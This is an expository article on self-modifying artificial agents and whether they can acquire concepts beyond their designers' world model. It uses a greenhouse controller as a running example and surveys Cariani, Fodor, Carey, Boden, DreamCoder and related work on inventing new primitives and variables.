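# Self-modification and the limits of an artificial agent's designed world model

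## The world model an agent is given, and what going beyond it would mean

An artificial agent is a machine or program that takes readings from its surroundings, computes what to do, and acts. A household thermostat is a simple agent, and a robot that sorts parcels is a more elaborate one. Before either starts work, people choose which instruments to attach, which quantities to track, and how to calculate one quantity from another. An agent's *designed world model* is the set of variables, possible states and rules of change that its makers give it to represent its surroundings. The model's *ontology* is the set of kinds of things and properties it can refer to.

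Every designed world model leaves something out. When the omission matters, an engineer usually works out what is missing, adds an instrument or a variable, and restarts the machine. Since the 1950s, researchers in cybernetics, robotics and machine learning have asked, in scattered work, whether the machine could do this itself. An agent is *self-modifying* if it changes its own sensors, representation, inference, evaluation or goals, rather than only learning within fixed machinery. Whether such an agent could come to understand something its makers never provided for depends first on what it means to go beyond a model, a phrase that covers several different achievements.

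### The parts of an agent

Suppose a controller runs a tomato greenhouse. It has a thermometer, a humidity sensor and a camera whose software reports only the share of green pixels in the picture. It operates a gas heater, a roof vent and a misting line. For some weeks the lower leaves have been turning yellow and the flowers dropping. The cause is ethylene, a colourless gas that plants produce as a hormone and that gas heaters also give off when they burn badly. It is entering the greenhouse through a leak in the heater's flue. Nothing in the controller represents ethylene, because its designers did not think of it.

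They did fix something in each of the controller's parts:

| Part | What the makers fixed in the controller |
|---|---|
| Sensors | A thermometer that reads in whole degrees, a hygrometer, and a camera that reports the share of green pixels |
| Effectors | Gas heater, roof vent, misting line |
| World model | Temperature, humidity, green share and the on/off states of the three effectors, with a formula that predicts tomorrow's green share as a weighted sum of today's temperature, humidity and green share |
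| Inference procedure | A nightly calculation that refits the weights in the formula to the last sixty days of readings |
| Evaluator | A test that compares the average green share in the two weeks after a change to the program with the two weeks before, and keeps the change if the figure rose |
| Goal | A healthy crop, where "healthy" means a green share above 60 per cent |

The division follows an old scheme of sensing, thinking and acting. In Cariani's (1998) version, the three form a loop in which an action changes the world, the changed world alters the next reading, and the new reading leads to another action. Cariani stresses that much of this is fixed in advance, because the sensors determine which distinctions a device can draw in the world and the effectors determine which basic actions it has. Whatever lies between them, from a simple reflex to an elaborate model with a long memory,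 maps those distinctions onto those actions.

Sensors and evaluators both take measurements, but Cariani (2001), in *Symbols and dynamics in the brain*, distinguishes them by their effects. A sensor reading of 14 degrees switches the heater on, which changes the controller's state but not its construction. A drop in the two-week average, measured by the evaluator, removes a rule from the program, which makes the controller a different device.

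When there is ethylene in the greenhouse, every part of the system works as designed, but the plants keep yellowing. The heater burns longest on cold nights, and burning gas produces water vapour as well as ethylene. The air is therefore slightly damper after those nights, so the nightly refit attributes the yellowing to humidity, and the controller cuts the misting. Different weights would also give wrong answers, because the formula has no term for ethylene.

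### Three meanings of "the domain its creators specified"

The phrase can mean the tasks people built the agent for, the variables its model can represent, or the physical differences its sensors register, whatever the model does with them. An agent can go beyond any one of these while staying within the others, as the controller shows.

Suppose the grower clears out the tomatoes in November and uses the greenhouse to dry onions. The controller now has to keep the air warm and dry, which its makers did not plan for. It needs different targets, but no new variables or instruments. This is a new task within the old world model. A controller that handled it well would show some flexibility, but it would be no closer to representing ethylene.

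Suppose the tomatoes are back and the controller can add a variable to its program that its makers didn't give it: the number of hours in the past three days when the heater burned with the vent shut. The controller has the same task and readings as before, plus a record of its own actions. Its predictions of the green share should still improve a good deal, because the new variable rises and falls roughly with the gas.

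The sensors can also change while the task and the variables stay the same. If someone replaces the whole-degree thermometer with one that resolves a hundredth of a degree, the controller registers draughts that did not affect it before, but the model still represents them as changes in temperature. If someone connected an ethylene detector to a spare input, the log would track the cause of the damage, but the controller would not use those readings because no term in its formula refers to them. Cariani makes the general point that a new sensor needs new machinery to process its output before the extra distinctions are useful.

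Whether ethylene lies beyond the sensors' limits is not obvious, because they cannot detect the gas directly but do respond to its effects. Two glasshouses, one with the gas and one without, can give the same readings for temperature, humidity and green share on a given morning. Over the following fortnight, the leaves in the house with the gas turn yellow. The camera picks this up, but late and mixed with the effects of drought, age and disease. An agent with a long record and freedom to act on the house therefore has more evidence about ethylene than an agent with the same instruments and only one morning's readings.

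### What a self-modifying agent changes

Writers differ on what separates self-modification from learning. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) includes any agent that uses its own experience to change its parameters, context, tools or architecture, with the explicit aim of doing better later. The controller meets this definition because it changes its weights every night. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) requires changes to the components that govern an agent's own learning and decisions. It describes the agent by five components: the space of hypotheses it can represent, the algorithm that updates them, the layer that decides which edits to accept, its memory, and its reward. The nightly refit doesn't change the space of formulas, the fitting method, or the test for accepting edits, so it is ordinary learning under this stricter definition. The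 stricter definition is the useful one here because new weights in the old formula never amount to a new concept.

Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, sorts systems by what they change, from the shallowest level to the deepest. At the lowest level, the system acts without changing its own organisation, as when the controller opens the vent. Above that come changes to low-level rules (the temperature at which the vent opens), then changes to the rules that control other rules (how the controller picks which rule to revise), and finally changes to the criterion by which the system judges its revisions. The controller would make this last kind of change if it gave up the green share as its measure of success. Koch also cautions that whether a system modifies *itself* depends on where its boundary is drawn. If a server in the maker's office rewrites the controller's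 rules each night, the answer depends on whether the server counts as part of the controller.

Current agents can already rewrite much of themselves. *Organon* (2026) describes an agent for scientific discovery that runs an evolutionary search over candidate solutions. The agent can revise how it schedules the search, which candidates it builds on, and how it varies and checks them. It can also revise its tools, its memory, its main loop, and its methods for diagnosing its own weaknesses. All of these are software, and none is a physical measuring device such as a thermometer. That absence would matter a great deal in Cariani's taxonomy, which long predates such systems.

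### Cariani's taxonomy of devices

In his doctoral dissertation, *On the Design of Devices with Emergent Semantic Functions* (1989), Cariani classifies devices as nonadaptive, computationally adaptive or semantically adaptive, depending on which of their parts can change with experience. Bird, Layzell and colleagues explain the scheme clearly in *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (2003), where they use it to ask what a machine would need to surprise its designers.

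A fixed device has hard-wired connections and always responds to the same situation in the same way. The greenhouse controller would be a fixed device if it lost its nightly refit and kept only a rule that opens the vent at 26 degrees. Bird and colleagues class most production-line robots as fixed devices too, and remark that such machines do very well within the niche people made them for.

A computationally adaptive device can change the mapping between its sensors and its effectors in response to feedback, while the categories at either end stay fixed. This class includes everything that learns in the ordinary sense, including the greenhouse controller. Such a device can even learn to respond to a property it has no sensor for. Bird and colleagues cite a Khepera, a small wheeled research robot without a weight sensor, that learned to tell objects it could lift with its gripper from objects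 too heavy for it, using only their size. Size worked as a substitute for weight as long as large objects were heavy and small ones light.

The third class consists of devices that make new *primitives*, which are basic elements that cannot be made by combining the others. Cariani's dissertation calls these devices semantically adaptive, and Bird and colleagues call them structurally adaptive. They change their physical structure and so construct sensors, effectors or control mechanisms that were not there before. Biological evolution has done this many times, and Bird and colleagues give colour vision as an example of a new sensor, flight as a new effector and the cerebral cortex as a new controller. The only two machines they could name that had made their own sensors were Gordon Pask's electrochemical ear of 1958 and a circuit from their own experiments that turned itself into a radio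 receiver.

Devices in this class have what Cariani calls a degree of epistemic autonomy. The designer of an ordinary learning machine has to foresee which features of the world will matter, and if the designer guesses wrong, the machine still has to work with the features it was given. A device that can alter its own sensors takes over part of that job. Cariani speaks of a degree because the autonomy is never complete, since the designer still chooses the materials and usually the evaluator.

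### New words and new letters

An analogy with writing helps explain the difference between adapting a mapping and making a primitive. In *L'émergence de nouveaux signaux primitifs dans les systèmes neuronaux*, Cariani (1997) uses new strings of existing letters to illustrate what he calls combinatoric emergence, and new kinds of letters to illustrate creative emergence. Twenty-six letters can form an enormous number of words, but combining them never produces a twenty-seventh letter.

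According to Bird and colleagues, the standard Khepera robot has eight infrared sensors and eight light sensors, each with 1,024 possible values, and two wheel motors with 81 possible settings each. If every value of every component counts as one primitive, the robot has at most 16,546 primitives. Together, the sixteen sensors can produce 1,024 to the sixteenth power different readings, or roughly 10 to the forty-eighth. A learning program would in practice never run out of new ways to group those readings, but no grouping could separate two situations that give the same sixteen values.

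Cariani distinguishes a new primitive from a new combination of old ones by what an observer needs in order to keep predicting the device. If the device's behaviour changes but the observer can still predict it from the same list of observable quantities, the device has only recombined what it had. If the observer has to add an independent quantity to the list, which adds a dimension to the model, the device has made a new primitive. An engineer who logs the greenhouse controller's readings and actions can apply this test. When the controller begins to count hours of burning with the vent shut, the engineer can compute the same count from the existing log, so the list stays the same. When it begins to respond to an ethylene detector, the engineer can no longer predict its actions from the existing log and has to record ethylene as well.

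Under this test, whether something is new depends on whose model is used for comparison. An engineer who had measured ethylene from the start would add nothing to the list, and would see the second case as only a controller starting to use a known quantity. This seems right, since the question is what the makers provided, so the agent should be compared with the makers' own list.

Retuning an old sensor is harder to classify. Cariani observes that altering an existing sensor changes what one dimension stands for but leaves the number of dimensions the same. For example, a filter over the greenhouse camera could make its one number respond to an early stage of leaf damage without adding a second number. Much of the robotics research on adaptive sensing has stayed close to this kind of adjustment. *Metasensor* (2024) describes a method by Olsson and colleagues in which a robot continuously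 adjusts how it divides up its sensor values to get the most information from them, because it cannot extend what the designer supplied. The same paper attributes the small number of studies on evolving sensors to the difficulty of physically changing a robot's parts.

Cariani concludes from his distinction, in his dissertation, that purely computational methods cannot generate new primitives, since a digital program only rearranges symbols that someone has completely specified. Stepney and Hoverd, in *Reflecting on Open-Ended Evolution*, define novelty differently, as new things, new kinds of things, and new kinds of kinds. They think a program can produce all three if it can rewrite its own model while it runs. Their example is a simulation of birds in which each bird reacts only to its neighbours. Flocks form on the screen, but the program contains no object called a flock. Stepney and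 Hoverd propose that the program should detect the recurring pattern, create a class of objects for it, and let the birds respond to flocks as such. The flocks could then form patterns of their own, and the program would need a further category, the aggregate, for things that consist of many members. Stepney and Hoverd describe an architecture for doing this and argue that it is necessary, but they do not present a run of a finished system.

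Under Cariani's test a flock is a word, a combination of existing elements, because anyone who has the birds' positions and velocities can work out where the flocks are. Stepney and Hoverd would probably agree, but they emphasize that a program with flocks among its objects behaves differently and can build things that the old program would never have built. Both descriptions are accurate, but they give different answers to whether the program has gone beyond its model, because Cariani counts what one can derive from the given elements, and Stepney and Hoverd count what the program can use as a unit.

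### When a new primitive is worth having

New units are easy to invent, but most are useless. For example, the controller could define a variable for days when the temperature in degrees equals the number of open flowers. Cao and Yang's *Beyond Fixed Representations* (July 2026) defines what makes a new primitive useful. It uses "primitive" more loosely than Cariani does, to mean any new unit that an agent adds to its vocabulary and can reuse.

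Their measure is description length, the number of bits (binary digits) that it takes to write something down in a given language. Call the agent's present language $\mathcal{L}$ and the new primitive $\pi$. Adding the one to the other gives a larger language $\mathcal{L}'$. The agent faces a family $F$ of tasks and has a search budget $B$, a limit on how much searching it can do. For a task $f$, let $L^{B}_{\mathcal{L}}(f)$ be the length of the shortest solution that the agent can find within the budget, and let it be infinite if the agent finds none. A primitive then has to meet two conditions. The first is that it repays its own cost across the family:

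$$L_{\mathcal{L}}(\pi) + \sum_{f \in F} L^{B}_{\mathcal{L}'}(f) \;<\; \sum_{f \in F} L^{B}_{\mathcal{L}}(f)$$

The second is that it brings some tasks within the budget, meaning that for at least some members $f$ of the family, $L^{B}_{\mathcal{L}}(f)$ is infinite but $L^{B}_{\mathcal{L}'}(f)$ is finite.

Suppose the greenhouse controller's records contain ten episodes of unexplained yellowing, and that accounting for each in its present language takes 50 bits, most of them spent on exceptions about cold nights and damp mornings. The ten together take 500 bits. The controller now defines a variable, exposure, as hours of burning with the vent shut. The definition takes 60 bits, and each episode can then be described in 30, which brings the total down to 360. With only three episodes, the total would be 150 bits with or without the new variable. This is why Cao and Yang insist on a family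 of tasks. Almost any label shortens the description of the one case it was invented for, whereas their own example, the concept of number, applies to five apples, seven chairs and three people, and to collections that nobody has looked at yet.

The second condition requires a definite budget. Suppose the controller tries every description of up to 50 bits, about two quadrillion in all. The answer to an eleventh puzzle, such as why the fruit ripens early at one end of the house, takes 70 bits to describe in the old language, so the search never finds it. With exposure as a ready-made unit, the same answer takes 45 bits, and the search finds it.

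The eleventh puzzle also exposes a flaw in the first condition as Cao and Yang write it. Before the change, the puzzle counts as infinitely long, so the total for the old language is infinite and any finite total beats it. A primitive that took a million bits to define and saved nothing on the first ten tasks would pass. If the family contains one further task that stays out of reach even with the new primitive, both totals are infinite and the comparison is meaningless. Applying the first condition only to tasks the agent could already solve fixes this and restores the comparison of 360 against 500. The second condition then handles the unsolved tasks. The repaired test is a little severe, because it rejects a primitive that makes new problems solvable without saving anything on old ones, and some good concepts may have begun that way. Adding a finite penalty for each unsolved task would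 let such primitives in, but the result would then depend on the size of the penalty.

Both conditions assume that the family of tasks can be inspected. But an agent deciding whether to keep a concept has only the tasks it has met so far. Cao and Yang see judging a primitive before its uses have appeared as a deeper obstacle than inventing one.

Cao and Yang also place existing systems on a ladder. On the lowest rung are systems that search once in a fixed vocabulary, and above them are systems that search repeatedly against a fixed test. Next come systems that extend their vocabulary while people supply the tasks and the test, such as DreamCoder, a program-writing system that stores recurring fragments of code as reusable functions. The top rung is for systems that revise their vocabulary and their standards of judgement together, and Cao and Yang place no existing system there. They base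 the ranking on their reading of how each system works, without measurements, and describe the framework as mainly diagnostic and conceptual. Still, the ranking fits what the definitions of self-modification suggest, which is that the machinery of search is the easiest part of an agent to open to revision and the standard of success is among the last.

### What an agent could express and what it can reach

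The 60 bits in the example are a length in the *old* language, so the controller could already express everything it expresses with "exposure" by writing out the definition each time. The two languages can express exactly the same things, but a search of limited length will find different things in each. Cao and Yang introduce their subject as making new problems expressible as well as solvable, but their formula captures only solvability.

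Every claim about what a self-modifying agent can come to understand depends on this difference. In learning theory, a learner's *hypothesis class* is the set of all models or predictors it can output. For the controller as built, that is the set of all weighted sums of its three readings. A self-modifying agent can exchange one class for another, so a single class no longer describes its limits. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) instead uses the agent's *reachable family*, which is the union of all the classes the agent can arrive at under its own policy for changing itself, given the utility that policy serves. This family can be far smaller than the set of models that the agent's programming language could express.

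If the controller can rewrite its formula in a general-purpose programming language, it can express any computable function of its logs, including the exposure variable. But the evaluator needs two weeks of live plants to judge an edit, which allows 26 trials a year, so trying each of a thousand candidate edits once would take 38 years. The controller may also never find the exposure variable. Suppose the variable takes two edits, one that counts hours of burning and one that checks the vent, and neither raises the green share without the other. The evaluator would reject each edit on its own, so the controller would never reach the combined formula, which the same evaluator would have kept. Trying edits in pairs would avoid this problem, but a thousand edits make 499,500 pairs, which would take about 19,000 years to test.

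A sensible designer would let the controller test its edits on stored readings, which takes seconds. That would remove most of the waiting and would probably be enough to find exposure. It doesn't help where the stored readings are the same with and without the gas, because a program in any language returns the same answer when it runs on identical logs.

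## Whether new concepts can be built from a fixed starting language

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued for more than thirty years that no learner can acquire a language more expressive than the one it starts with. He was writing about human minds, but the argument covers anything that learns by testing hypotheses, including programs. If he was right, any concept an agent invents could already be expressed in the language its makers gave it.

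### Fodor's argument

Fodor published the argument in *The Language of Thought* (1975) and returned to it in *LOT 2* (2008). It goes roughly like this:

1. To learn a concept is to form a hypothesis about what falls under it and to confirm the hypothesis against examples.
2. A learner has to frame the hypothesis in concepts it already has.
3. The correct hypothesis about a concept C contains C, or something that does the same work, so a learner that can frame it already has C.
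4. Nobody can learn a concept they already have.
5. So testing hypotheses is not a way of learning concepts.

Suppose the greenhouse controller has to learn which nights harm the crop, and the right hypothesis is that a night is harmful if the heater burns for hours with the vent shut. To state this hypothesis, the controller needs terms for the heater, the vent, hours and "and". With those terms, it could describe such a night before any leaves turned yellow. It learned from the yellow leaves that such nights harm the crop, but it didn't get the concept of such a night from them.

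In 1975 Fodor thought that people could learn concepts that have parts, such as "bachelor", by combining "unmarried" and "man". But he thought that most everyday concepts, such as giraffe or fork, have no parts and so must be innate. In *LOT 2* he argued that concepts with parts can't be learned either, because anyone who can think "unmarried man" already has the concept "bachelor", even without a word for it.

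A neural network's architecture fixes which functions its weights can produce, and training selects one of those functions. Neural networks are therefore not a counterexample to the first premise, even though training adjusts their weights without any explicit hypothesis. *fodor on concepts* (2013), a post on the linguistics blog Faculty of Language, makes the general point that data can rank the hypotheses in a given space, but a theory of induction does not supply the space.

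Another weakness of the first premise is that it covers only learning, and a learner can acquire a concept in other ways. If the grower wires an ethylene detector to the controller and adds a term for its readings, the controller gains a concept that its old language could not define, without testing any hypothesis. Fodor's argument therefore applies to an agent that is supposed to reason its way to a new concept from the ones it has, but not to self-modification of this kind.

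Deigan (2021), in *Don't Trust Fodor's Guide in Monte Carlo*, argues against the third premise. Having a concept is an ability, and Fodor infers that a learner had this ability because it once framed a hypothesis using the concept. That inference fails if the success was luck, just as one lucky bullseye doesn't show that a beginner is able to hit bullseyes. Many cognitive scientists think that minds produce hypotheses by random sampling, which can assemble a concept that the learner could not have produced on demand. If the hypothesis passes its tests and the learner keeps it, the learner has the concept from then on, so learning the concept did not require already having it.

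The definition of exposure took 60 bits in the controller's language, so a generator of random bits would produce it only about once in $2^{60}$ draws, or a little over a quintillion. A usable sampler therefore has to favour some combinations strongly, and something has to supply that bias. Deigan's reply also doesn't remove the limit on expression, since a sampler can only draw what its language can express.

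How much that limit matters depends on the language. It is severe for the controller as built, which can output only weighted sums of three readings, because no choice of weights makes such a sum count hours of burning. If the controller can write programs over its logs, it can express any computable function of everything it has recorded. Fodor's conclusion still holds in that case, but it excludes very little that the controller could use.

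### Learning to count

The psychologist Susan Carey rejects the first premise. In *The Origin of Concepts* (2009) she describes a process she calls bootstrapping, and her main example is how children come to understand whole numbers. Infants begin with one system that keeps track of up to three or four separate objects and another that registers larger quantities approximately. Neither can represent exactly seven. At about two, children learn to recite "one, two, three, four" as they would a nursery rhyme. They work out what "one" means, some months later what "two" means, and then "three". They then notice that each further word in the list goes with one more object, and they extend the pattern to all the words they can recite, so that "seven" comes to mean an exact number.

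The words are placeholders, symbols that have a position in a structure before they have a meaning. Carey claims that the child gets the meaning from the structure and an analogy, rather than selecting it from hypotheses it could already form.

*Could preschoolers learn to reason deductively?*, a blog post on cognitive development, explains why a follower of Fodor would not be persuaded. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green before a certain date or blue after it. Only someone who already had the concepts of green, blue, dates and "or" could learn what the word meant. Similarly, a new placeholder is a new symbol, but it may still express a combination of concepts the learner already has.

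Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield raised a more specific objection to bootstrapping in *Giving the Boot to the Bootstrap* (2006). A child who has matched the first few number words to the first few quantities has evidence that fits more than one number system. The words might repeat in a cycle, like the hours on a clock, so that the same word applied to one, eleven and twenty-one objects. The child's experience of small sets doesn't rule this out. To arrive at the ordinary numbers, the child has to assume that each number has exactly one successor and that the sequence never returns to its start. But that assumption makes up most of the concept of whole number, so bootstrapping seems to require the concept it was meant to produce.

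Part of this complaint applies to all induction, since any finite set of examples fits many rules. A child might also favour the unending list because of a bias in how it generalises, without being able to represent the alternative. That would be enough for Carey's account of how children acquire the concept, but it would not show that the concept could not be built from the child's starting equipment, which she needs to show to refute Fodor on expression. Her account is better evidence that placeholders and analogies can extend a learner's reach to a concept it could not use before.

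### Exploring a space and transforming it

A similar dispute exists in research on creativity. In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden describes a conceptual space as a style of thinking with its own rules, such as tonal harmony. People explore the space by finding things its rules permit, and transform it by changing or dropping a rule so that they can think of things that were impossible before. One of her examples is August Kekulé's proposal that the carbon atoms of benzene form a ring, when chemists had thought of such molecules as open chains. On this view, an agent that changes its own rules does something different in kind from one that searches within them.

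The computer scientist Geraint Wiggins formalised Boden's account in 2006 and concluded that exploration and transformation differ in level. Let $\mathcal{U}$ be the universe of all possible concepts. A set of rules $R$ defines the conceptual space within $\mathcal{U}$, a second set $T$ determines how the system moves through that space, and a third set $E$ assigns value to what it finds. The system explores the space by applying $T$ within it, and transforms the space by replacing $R$ with another set $R'$.

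But $R$ and $R'$ are both expressions in some language $\mathcal{L}$ for writing rules, and all the rule sets that one can write in $\mathcal{L}$ form a universe. The system moves from $R$ to $R'$ within that universe by some higher-level method and judges the move by some higher-level standard. So transforming the lower space is exploring the higher one. For the controller, "weighted sums of three readings" and "weighted sums of three readings and exposure" are two short texts in the same programming language, and a search through texts can go from one to the other.

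*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) reaches a similar place from the theory of computation. It puts everything an agent can change into a single state, including its problem-solver, its memory, its training procedure, its evaluator and the component that proposes improvements. One fixed rule $T^A$ then takes each state to the next:

$$s_{t+1} = T^A(s_t)$$

The letter $A$ stands for a declared outside resource that the rule may consult, such as a source of answers. An observer can describe the agent's whole history as one unchanging program with access to $A$, however thoroughly the agent rewrites its parts. Rewriting the evaluator or the improver therefore never lets the agent compute anything that a fixed program with access to $A$ could not.

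Even Stepney and Hoverd's design for a self-rewriting bird simulation has this form. The program is allowed to rewrite the components that detect patterns and turn them into classes. But it runs on a virtual machine, and it cannot change one part of that machine, a constraint that stops the simulation from dissolving into chaos.

Wiggins's result depends on the universe $\mathcal{U}$ and the rule language staying fixed. A learner that starts with every computable hypothesis has no larger computable space to expand into. But an agent that acquires a new detector can think about things outside the old $\mathcal{U}$, and the result does not cover this case.

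Within one language, then, self-modification does not widen what an agent can express, but it can greatly change how long the agent takes to find an answer. The answer to the puzzle about early ripening took 70 bits in the controller's old language and 45 once exposure was a ready-made unit. A search through all descriptions in order of length therefore has about $2^{25}$ (33 million) times fewer to examine in the new language. If the longer search would take a century, the shorter one takes about a minute and a half. Whether to call that a difference in kind is partly a matter of taste, but it can determine whether an agent with a limited life finds the answer at all.

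### Uses that nobody can list

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, hold that a general-purpose language does not help. Their argument concerns affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that surroundings offer to a creature with goals. An engine block drives a car, but it can also serve as a tractor's chassis, a paperweight or a tool for cracking coconuts. Roli and colleagues say that nobody can list all the uses of such an object in advance, because the uses depend on goals and circumstances that keep changing. They also say that nobody can deduce one use from another, because different uses can depend on unrelated properties, such as the block's weight for holding down paper and its corners for cracking coconuts.

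An algorithm, they continue, works by deduction from an ontology that someone has defined for it. A planning program could discover that the block cracks coconuts if its makers had listed the block's hard, sharp corners among its properties and specified that sharp corners break breakable things and that coconuts are breakable. But the use would then already be implicit in what the makers supplied. Learning from data doesn't change this, because induction relates categories that the program already has. They conclude that algorithms, unlike organisms, can't find new affordances, and that general intelligence is impossible for anything equivalent to a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

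The weak step in the argument is the inference that no algorithm can reach the new concepts because nobody can list them. Computability theory provides a counterexample. Consider all programs that take a number and always finish with a number as their result. Suppose a program could list exactly these programs as $P_1, P_2, P_3, \ldots$ Then we could write a program $D$ that, given $n$, runs $P_n$ on $n$ and adds one. $D$ always finishes, so it must be on the list at some position $k$. But given $k$, $D$ returns one more than $P_k$ does, so $D$ cannot be $P_k$. This contradiction shows that no program can produce the complete list. Yet each program that belongs on it is a finite text in an ordinary programming language, and a search through all texts in order of length eventually reaches it, so a general-purpose language need not list in advance everything it can later express.

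Hardware provides another counterexample. In experiments by Bird and his colleagues, an evolutionary search, which is an algorithm, produced the circuit that worked as a radio receiver. The search exploited a physical property of the components that nobody had entered into any ontology. Roli and colleagues come close to admitting this possibility when they imagine a robot that bumps into the engine block at random and finds out that the block is hard and sharp. They object that the robot can't know that this property matters, and that reaching the goal through several such steps would be blind luck over an unknown stretch of time. That may well be so, but the objection is about how long the search takes, and it applied to biological evolution too.

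*Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) offers a more careful version of the claim. It accepts that a fixed program can run through every possible line of development, and places the limit in choosing one of them. Its theorem rules out a closed, fixed architecture that commits at every step to a distinction containing information absent from its history so far. This is easy to see for deterministic programs, because anyone who has the program can recompute its first million steps and needs only about 20 more bits to specify where to stop. The theorem doesn't cover a controller that receives three readings an hour or a program with a source of random numbers, because both take in new information and so aren't closed.

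Roli and colleagues' claim that organisms can do what no Turing machine can has less support than their confident tone suggests. In *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026) are open to the idea that life and cognition go beyond computation, but point out that every proof of undecidability in physics relies on some infinity in the model, so it shows something about the model, not about nature.

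Roli and colleagues also maintain that an AI agent's outputs depend only on its inputs and not on the history of its internal organisation. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* objects that a language model's trained weights and its record of the current conversation are such a history. The controller has one too, since its response to the same morning's readings depends on the last sixty days. Roli and colleagues mean more than memory. They are referring to the way a living thing continually rebuilds itself, but they don't show that finding a new use for an engine block requires such rebuilding.

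Two of their points still hold. First, designers provide the evaluation function even for systems that learn without an explicit task, so the program has no standard of its own for what is worth noticing. Second, a solution may need several properties at once and show no sign of progress until it has them all. The controller had this difficulty when neither half of the exposure variable raised the green share by itself.

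### Programs that made their own variables

Several programs have added to their own vocabulary. Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko did so around 1980, though the main question about them is who judges the results. Gary Drescher's schema mechanism, described in *Made-Up Minds* (1991), is closer to the controller's problem with an unseen cause. The program controls a simulated body with a hand and an eye in a small grid world. It starts with a few basic actions and some on/off items, such as whether the hand is touching something. From experience it builds schemas, each of which predicts the result of an action in a given context.

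Some schemas work only part of the time. For example, reaching to a certain spot leads to contact only if an object is there, and no item records whether one is when the eye is turned elsewhere. Drescher's program looks for schemas that are unreliable overall but tend to keep working for a while once they have worked. For each one, it creates a synthetic item, a new state element that stands for whatever unobserved condition makes the schema succeed. It switches the item on after a success, and off after a failure or once enough time has passed that the condition would usually have ended. In this way the program comes to represent objects that stay in place when it isn't looking at or touching them.

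A synthetic item identifies a condition by what it does. In the greenhouse, the exposure variable only counts hours of burning. If the grower repairs the flue, exposure stays high on cold nights but the leaves stay green, so the variable no longer predicts yellowing. An element that stood for "whatever it is that yellows the leaves after such nights" would be more useful. It would represent ethylene, even if the controller had no idea that ethylene is a gas. The controller could learn that the condition no longer follows burning, and later that a crate of ripe fruit, which also gives off ethylene, brings it back.

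Fodor could answer that the program could express "whatever makes this work" from the start, and he would be right, because Drescher built in the template. Drescher also supplied the initial items, the actions, the form of the schemas and the rule for creating synthetic items. The program added synthetic items for the particular hidden conditions of its world and connected them to everything else.

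DreamCoder, a program-writing system that Kevin Ellis and colleagues described in 2021, alternates between searching for solutions to a set of tasks and storing code that recurs in the solutions it has found. It also trains a neural network to guess which functions a new task will need. On exercises with lists of numbers, it built a function that filters a list, then one that finds the largest element, then one that finds the $n$-th largest. With that last function, it could sort a list in a few steps. The sorting program is far longer when written in the original operations, and the group estimated that finding it by brute-force search would take many times the age of the universe.

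The same method would let the controller find exposure, which it could never find in a single search because the definition takes 60 bits and its search limit is 50. If it had already stored "hours of burning" as a function, because that function helps to predict tomorrow's temperature, the rest of the definition might take 35 bits, which is within the limit. In Cariani's analogy, DreamCoder makes new words but no new letters. People supplied the operations, the tasks and the test of a correct solution, and Cao and Yang add that this kind of system has so far worked only in narrow formal domains.

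Boyuan Chen and colleagues started with less structure in *Automated Discovery of Fundamental Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (2022). They trained a neural network on videos of moving systems to predict the next frames from the preceding ones. The network compressed each input into 64 numbers. They then estimated how many independent quantities those numbers contained, and trained a second network to compress them to that many. For a double pendulum, which physicists describe with two angles and two angular velocities, the estimate was 4.7, close to the correct figure of four. The estimates were 8 for a lava lamp and 24 for a fire, but nobody knows the correct figures for those systems.

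Nobody gave the networks angles or velocities, so in that sense the variables were new. Two of the four variables for the double pendulum corresponded loosely to the angles of its arms, and the group could not interpret the other two. Here too, people made the important choices. They pointed the camera, decided that the network should predict future frames, and assumed that a fixed set of continuous quantities describes the system. They also gave the network whole pictures, whereas the controller's camera reports only one number per picture, and compressing that number cannot show which leaves turned yellow first.

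### Noticing that a language has failed

An agent also has to know when to look for new concepts. Poor predictions alone aren't enough to show that it needs them, because noise, too little data or badly fitted weights also produce poor predictions. Olivieri and Hernández (2026), in *Sheaf-Theoretic Transport and Obstruction for Detecting Scientific Theory Shift in AI Agents*, propose a test modeled on sheaf theory, a branch of mathematics about when local descriptions fit together into a global one. The agent fits its theory separately in conditions where it is known to work and in new conditions, then compares the two fits where the conditions overlap. If some adjustment within the existing language removes the disagreement, the theory carries over, which they call transport. Otherwise, the agent needs to extend the language.

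The running example is the addition of velocities. In everyday mechanics, a ball thrown at speed $v$ from a train moving at speed $u$ travels at $u + v$. If both speeds are a tenth of the speed of light, this rule gives 0.2 times the speed of light, close to the correct relativistic figure of 0.198. If both are eight tenths, it gives 1.6, but the correct figure is 0.976. Changing a constant would not fix the error, because the old theory has no concept of a speed that nothing can exceed.

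The controller could run this test on its own records. When it fits its formula to warm nights, with the heater off, damp air appears harmless to the plants, but when it fits the formula to cold nights, damp air appears harmful. On mild nights both versions apply, and they forecast different green shares from the same readings. No single weight for humidity fits both sets of nights, which is a good reason to suspect a missing variable.

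Olivieri and Hernández combine five measures of failure into one score: errors of fit, disagreement on the overlap, violated constraints, failure to recover the old theory as a limiting case, and a penalty for a more complicated representation. Without the penalty, adding a variable would nearly always score best. They tested the score on small artificial cases drawn from physics. Some cases needed only an adjustment, and others needed an extension. The intended change usually had the lowest score. However, each case came with a finite set of candidate changes, so the method only had to select the right extension, not invent it. They present the score as a diagnostic component and say that it doesn't solve open-ended theory invention.

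Other systems from 2026 combine diagnosis with revision. *Self-Revising Discovery Systems for Science* (2026), by Wang and Buehler, defines a discovery as a verified change in the types of things a system can record. The system translates all its old results into the new scheme, and whatever the new scheme contains beyond that translation counts as the discovery. This criterion of novelty doesn't depend on whether anyone is surprised.

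One of their systems revises a model of how proteins flex, and accepts a revision only if it shortens the combined description of model and data, much as Cao and Yang's first condition requires. Under the law it accepted, the flexibility of each part of a protein chain depends on how far that part joins in the slow movements of the whole. Their other system, which studied networks of fibres, replaced a count of fibres with a measure that includes their direction, because the new measure predicted stiffness better. Measures of fibre direction are standard in materials science, so this system adopted a better vocabulary that people already had. Both systems used statistical criteria from the 1970s to decide what to keep.

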